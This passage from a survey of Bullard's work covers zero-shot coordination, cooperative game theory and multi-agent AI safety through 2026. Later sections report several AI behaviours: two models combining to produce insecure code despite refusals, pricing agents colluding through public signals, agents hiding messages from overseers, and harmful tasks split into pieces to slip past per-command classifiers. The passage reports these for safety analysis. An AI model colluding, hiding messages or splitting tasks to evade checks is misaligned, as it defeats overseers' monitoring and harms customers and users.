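Other-play can itself leave agents trained apart unable to coordinate. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed this with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, two players gain a point if they pull the same lever and lose one if they do not. In the first round they can only pick at random. If they match, they can both repeat their choice in the second round or both switch. The two plans work equally well when both players follow the same one, so other-play may learn either. If one player has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they will always fail in the second round after matching in the first.

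Treutlein and colleagues proposed a tie-breaking rule in which each designer trains several policies and picks the one that scores highest on a function that all designers share. They proved that this rule solves the problem as they had formalised it, but then rejected the formalisation because agreeing on an arbitrary function is the kind of prior arrangement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to exclude. They suggested that designers should be free to share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and conceded that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

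Foerster co-authored both other-play and this critique. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025), which he also co-authored, acknowledges that its own extension of other-play cannot solve the two-lever game. Bullard's signalling game avoids the difficulty because its costs and frequencies leave only one best code. But Quasi-Equivalence Discovery trains its agents with other-play, so it has no way of its own to choose between several incompatible solutions.

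The evidence for the algorithm is also narrow. The agents were networks with no hidden layers, the game had five intents, and each message was a single signal. Bullard and colleagues set the costs and the weight of energy in training by hand. They kept only the best tenth of the trained policies, which mattered because, as they noted, the algorithm can learn false symmetries from poor codes. They did not return to the robot arms, where many more movements are roughly equivalent.

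The rewards were also fully shared, so the results do not extend to senders who could gain by misleading the receiver. Neither paper tested a human partner, who would have to know roughly which movements take the robot little energy and which intents are common in its work. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), which cites Bullard's 2020 paper, came closer to human language by penalising complexity instead of energy. Its agents developed colour vocabularies similar in size to those of human languages, but they trained only in self-play, so the result does not show that a person could understand them.

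### Later work on unfamiliar partners

Researchers have since made much more progress on Hanabi than on invented signals. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided using symmetries. They trained all levels of agent at the same time, with each level learning to respond to the one below. The method was competitive with other approaches, although Hu and colleagues had failed to make a similar idea work in 2020. Bullard and colleagues argued that this kind of reasoning cannot start in their game, because signals have no meaning at the lowest level for the next level to build on.

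Muglich and colleagues did the work closest to Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, also learning symmetries from trained agents. They looked for relabellings that preserve a good policy's score, even if they alter the details of the game. In Hanabi, their agents averaged 21.6 with partners they had not trained with, compared with 8.6 for other-play with known symmetries and 4.0 for self-play. They described their method as the first symmetry-based one to improve zero-shot coordination without prior information about the environment. They did not cite Quasi-Equivalence Discovery, which had done this in a much smaller game four years earlier.

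In Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen, the new agents averaged 15.8 with strangers, compared with 6.7 for self-play agents. With familiar partners, however, the new agents scored only 28, compared with 162 for self-play agents.

Bullard and colleagues argued that entropy penalties, which reward agents for keeping their choices varied, do not allow zero-shot coordination without further assumptions. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later found, in *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*, that a simpler method can greatly improve cross-play. Agents train in the ordinary way but with unusually strong entropy rewards, then switch to their preferred actions. The two positions are compatible because designers who all choose strong entropy rewards have agreed on a learning method, which is itself a further assumption. However, entropy alone still cannot give a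 free signal a meaning.

In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead blocked off parts of the environment during training to expose agents to a wider range of imperfect partners. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, including with human partners.

Unlike Bullard's agents, language models already share a language, but this advantage does not make their choices match reliably. In the signalling game of *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), pairs of different models succeeded on 53% to 83% of a set of words. Same-model pairs scored 100% on that set by construction, which exaggerates the gap, but the mixed pairs still failed often.

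In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models on a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, which is cheap talk, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. If they haven't agreed on what the light means, guessing from it averages 0 points, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

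Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro chose "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog, and both described their choice as natural. Telling models that their partner was an identical copy made them do worse. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, had chosen the safe option almost every time in the original game. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

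Shared language did help in some games. When models wrote programs to play a game with options named A and C and actions numbered 1 and 2, they nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2. Older methods that ignore names can only get a safer, lower reward. But conventions based on alphabetical order are fragile because the order can change between languages, as it does for "cat" and "dog" in English and *Katze* and *Hund* in German.

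Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short set of written principles for avoiding any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace. These principles are close to a plain-language version of other-play. With them, models that chose their moves one at a time failed less often in five or six of nine games, depending on the model, but programs written by models improved in only two. In games where the players had time to establish a convention during play, the principles led them to keep choosing the safe option instead.

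## Cooperative AI and the alignment of groups of agents, 2021 to 2026

After the Facebook papers, Bullard also worked on agents with different goals. This work began with the NeurIPS workshop on cooperative AI, which Bullard and four co-organisers held online on 14 December 2021.

### The 2021 workshop

The five organisers argued for the field in a joint abstract for NeurIPS. They called the human ability to cooperate "a key ingredient in the success of our species" and noted that cooperation problems range from highway driving to climate change. As AI agents play a larger role in people's lives, they will need similar abilities. The organisers named four: understanding how others behave, finding common ground for communication, making credible commitments, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

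*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes (a co-organiser of the workshop) and six others, had already organised the field around the same four abilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of the first workshop, also from 2020, is very similar. The 2021 abstract treats cooperation as good throughout and does not discuss groups that cooperate at other people's expense, which became a central worry in later work.

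The programme from NeurIPS (2021) included talks well outside machine learning, on cultural evolution and the use of randomness in democracy. Bullard moderated the panel discussion with Dafoe (then at DeepMind), Fei Fang of Carnegie Mellon, Chris Amato of Northeastern and Elizabeth Adams of Stanford. A moderator mostly asks questions, so the panel is not good evidence of Bullard's views.

### Setting a negotiator's goals in words

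Dorsa Sadigh, who spoke at the workshop about conventions between people and AI, later wrote *Reward Design with Language Models* with Bullard and two Stanford colleagues (Kwon, Xie et al., 2023). The paper presents an easier way to specify an agent's reward. It is hard to write a formula for a "versatile" negotiator, so the user describes the behaviour in words or gives a few examples. After each practice round, the language model GPT-3 evaluates whether what happened matches the user's wishes, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if GPT-3 outputs yes and 0 if it outputs no.

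The researchers tested this on the Ultimatum Game (one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses), four other two-player games, and a negotiation over books, hats and balls. Across the three tests, the agents met the user's objective an average of 35 percentage points more often than agents trained with a simpler substitute for the reward. In the negotiation, they met it 80% of the time, compared with 33% for agents trained with the substitute and 84% for agents trained on the true reward.

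Ten people then supplied examples of a style they wanted and rated how well the resulting agents matched it. These agents averaged 3.72 out of 5, while agents that had learned from the same examples with the labels reversed averaged 1.56. This shows that the examples steered the agents, but it is a weak test of how well, because the comparison agents had learned to do the opposite of what the user wanted.

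Each of these agents served one user, which did not always benefit both sides. "Push-over" agents reached a deal in every negotiation, but "competitive" agents did so in only 88% and "stubborn" ones in 82%. Without a deal, both sides got nothing. Two stubborn agents might do even worse, but Kwon and colleagues did not test this because they trained each agent against a fixed partner.

### Dividing what a group earns

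Agents that agree to work together still have to share the proceeds. Cooperative game theory studies which coalitions, or groups of agents that can make binding agreements, will form and how their members will divide what they earn.

Bullard is one of 14 authors, all at Google DeepMind, of a paper on one of the field's main ideas. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, define the core as the set of ways to divide the total so that no group would earn more by leaving. If v(C) is what a coalition C can earn by itself and p(C) is what its members receive in total, a division is in the core when

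p(C) ≥ v(C) for every possible coalition C.

Sometimes no such division exists. Suppose that any two of three agents can do a job worth 1, and that the third adds nothing. Each pair must then receive at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every agent twice, so the agents would need at least 1.5 between them, but they have only 1 to share. The least core comes closest to a solution by letting each coalition fall short by at most ε, with ε as small as possible. Here it gives each agent ⅓, which leaves every pair ⅓ short.

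The difficulty is the number of coalitions, since 100 agents can form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and each one adds a condition. The researchers' algorithm starts by paying everyone equally. It then repeatedly draws a random batch of coalitions, finds those that are more than ε short, shifts pay towards their members, and adjusts ε. In 2,500 random voting games with 100 agents, it usually got closer to the least core than the leading earlier method did in the same time. The earlier method sometimes did better when a coalition needed about half of the total votes. The researchers could check each answer against only 50,000 coalitions, so the true shortfalls may be larger than they measured.

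The "agents" in the paper's tests were voters, points in a network, or pieces of a model's training data, and none of the tests involved a team of AI agents. The paper therefore provides a tool for the approach Bullard later recommended but does not show that the approach works for aligning groups.

### Bullard's argument about groups

Bullard set out that approach in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, a short talk that FAR.AI posted in April 2025, and does not appear to have made the same argument in any other public talk or interview.

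Bullard began the talk with artificial general intelligence (AGI), described as AI systems "at least as capable as humans at most tasks". Bullard argued that people usually define AGI by what an individual agent can do, whereas much of what living things achieve depends on groups. This is a largely fair description of the field. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, also found that most safety methods assume a single powerful system. But the paper credited Eric Drexler with arguing in 2019 that superintelligence was more likely to come from many limited AI services working together, so the alternative was not new.

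Bullard then said that groups can do things their members cannot. The examples were construction workers, ants that form a bridge for other ants to cross, and immune cells that attack a cancer cell together. The difference between the builders and the ants matters for safety because someone can inspect an architect's plan before work starts, but no ant has a plan of the bridge. Bullard mentioned both planned and emergent abilities without saying which kind AI groups would have.

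Bullard then asked whether a group with abilities beyond those of any member would "begin to move beyond AGI towards Artificial Super Intelligence", and called this a more philosophical question. The examples don't answer it, because a bridge of ants shows only that a group can do more than a single ant. If each member already matches a person, the group should be compared with a human organisation, which can also do a great deal that no individual can.

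Tomašev and colleagues claim more modestly that a network of agents might reach AGI even if each member falls short of it. Under their proposed test, the network would have to routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence.

The question closest to alignment was how to align a highly capable group "in terms of values and outcomes" when its members have different skills and several objectives to satisfy. Bullard called the challenges of such groups novel and unexplored. "Unexplored" goes too far, because *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had surveyed them at length two months earlier. However, the survey supports the main point. If two people want incompatible things and each has a perfectly loyal agent, the agents can still end up in conflict.

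In the talk *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Vincent Conitzer described a game in which designers had almost aligned the agents with people, but the only stable outcome was terrible for everyone.

### A small coalitional skill game

Bullard proposed cooperative game theory, particularly the coalitional skill game, for thinking about groups of agents. In this game, each agent has certain skills, and a coalition can do a task only if its members together have all the skills it requires. The coalition's value comes from all the tasks it can do. The problem is to divide the agents into the best teams.

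The following example uses invented numbers and is not from Bullard's talk. A company has four software agents. A and C can write code (skill 1), B can test it (skill 2), and D can test code and read customer records (skills 2 and 3). The company has three kinds of task:

- Building a tested program takes skills 1 and 2 and is worth 4.
- Looking up a record takes skill 3 and is worth 1.
- Writing a program to analyse records takes skills 1 and 3 and is worth 2.

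Each team may do every task it is able to do, once per task. Now suppose C, unlike A, can also send files outside the company. If C and D are on the same team, they could leak customer records, and the company puts the cost of that risk at 5.

| Teams | Value | Value after the safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 1 | 1 |
| All four together | 7 | 2 |
| AB and CD | 4 + 7 = 11 | 6 |
| AD and BC | 7 + 4 = 11 | 11 |

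Before counting the safety cost, the last two arrangements are equally good. After counting it, pairing A with D and B with C is clearly best. With these numbers, the company happens to lose nothing by being careful, but if A could not write code, avoiding the risky pair would reduce the value of the company's work.

The game contains two kinds of gain. The first comes from combining skills, since A and B can build a tested program together that neither could build alone. The second comes from splitting the single team of four into two pairs, which raises the total from 7 to 11 because both pairs build a program. If the company needs only one program, the split adds nothing.

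It also matters who bears the risk. Suppose the four agents have different owners, who share the 11 according to the core, so that each of the pairs AB, CD, AD and BC must receive at least what it could earn on its own. Because the total is only 11, each pair receives exactly that. C and D therefore get 7 between them, the same as they would earn as a team. If a leak would hurt only the customers, C and D lose nothing by forming the dangerous pair. A charge of 5 on that pair would cut its earnings to 2. Tomašev and colleagues recommend charges of this kind, modelled on pollution taxes, for markets in which AI agents trade with one another.

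### What the model leaves out

Whoever sets up the game has to list every skill and every task. This suits a company assigning work, but not a search for abilities that nobody expected, because an analyst who lists "leak the records" as something C and D can do together has already found the danger. The model therefore describes Bullard's construction workers much better than the ants.

The safety risk raises a similar problem, since Bullard suggested weighing it against the value of the tasks but did not say how to measure it. Researchers can sometimes measure it by experiment when they know which agents will be combined. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which Jones and others used two language models to produce insecure code. One model was capable but usually refused harmful requests, and the other was weaker but refused less often. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time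 by itself, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. In the terms of the skill game, the task needed both capability and compliance, and safety tests on either model alone would not have revealed the danger.

Testing every combination of models would be harder, because twenty models can form more than a million groups. Random sampling, which made the core easier to estimate, would help find dangerous pairs. If a coin toss decides whether each model joins a group, any given pair will appear together in a quarter of the groups on average, but a particular set of ten will appear together in only one in 1,024.

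Cooperative game theory also assumes that agreements are binding, which may be the hardest condition to meet among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that a method for making promises credible also makes threats credible. Their survey divides failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict between agents with different goals; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete.

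Collusion is a problem for any theory that measures a group's success by what its members earn, because sellers who fix a price earn more at their customers' expense. In experiments for Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents competing on price colluded through public signals without contacting one another, according to a Chinese-language summary by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. To detect such behaviour, Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching transaction records for suspicious patterns among supposedly independent agents.

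They also give a reason why groups could be easier to control than one very capable system. Overseers can watch and regulate the messages agents send one another, whereas the reasoning inside a single model is hard to read. This advantage depends on overseers being able to understand the messages, but Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that agents can hide information in text that looks innocent.

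### What large teams of agents can do

By 2026, developers were running teams of agents large enough to test part of Bullard's argument. The best evidence comes from a comparison in Anthropic's study. Forty-five agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and shared a forum where they could review one another's finds, while other agents independently searched assigned parts of the code.

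冷眸 reports that the team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the team also generated about 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces), compared with the independent agents' 6.5 million, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. About half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, the two approaches needed roughly the same number of tokens per flaw.

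That looks mostly like parallel work, but only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and the team's members chose where to look, specialised and built their own tools. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a stronger case, in which agents used methods that others had posted on a shared message board, and may have succeeded only because of this. The skill game cannot represent this, because its agents never learn from their teammates.

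Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led and the other 999 helped, claiming tasks and sharing notes through a database. The team finished in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days and used three times as many tokens.

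The two runs differed in more than team size. The larger team used a newer model and began with 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. Martin also chose its task partly because the work could be split up. The agents worked at most 28,700 hours in total, which would take a single agent a little over three years without a break. The team really can finish in just over a day, and for some purposes speed is what matters, but this does not show that one agent with enough time would fail.

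Under the rules of Bullard's skill game, this team should not have gained anything by working together. All of its agents ran the same model with the same tools, so adding more agents added no new skills. The voting games in the paper on the core are a better fit. In these games, each agent contributes an amount, such as its hours of work, and the group succeeds once the total is high enough.

Anthropic's staff also planned the coordination. They decided that there would be a leader and told it to divide up the work, although the agents organised the details themselves. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent" only for behaviour that is more than the sum of the parts. In early 2025 they knew of no clear case of a group of advanced AI agents acting as an agent in its own right, and the proof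 is not one either.

Safety measures for the Fermat team included sandboxes without internet access, a classifier that checked each command before it ran, and a separate monitor that later reviewed the team's actions. Checks on single commands can miss a harmful task that agents have divided into harmless-looking pieces, so reviewing the whole team's actions together matters more as teams grow.

Groups of agents can also do worse than a single agent. In Anthropic's study, when the information needed for a decision was split among agents, even the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than one agent that had all the information. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested agents that shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order, on behalf of several simulated users. In all four settings, the users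 as a group did worse when each had their own agent than when one agent served them all.

This is the closest test so far of Bullard's question about members with several objectives, and it supports the concern behind that question. Ordinary remedies helped. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget, and Paliskara and colleagues fixed many of the food-order failures by preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages.
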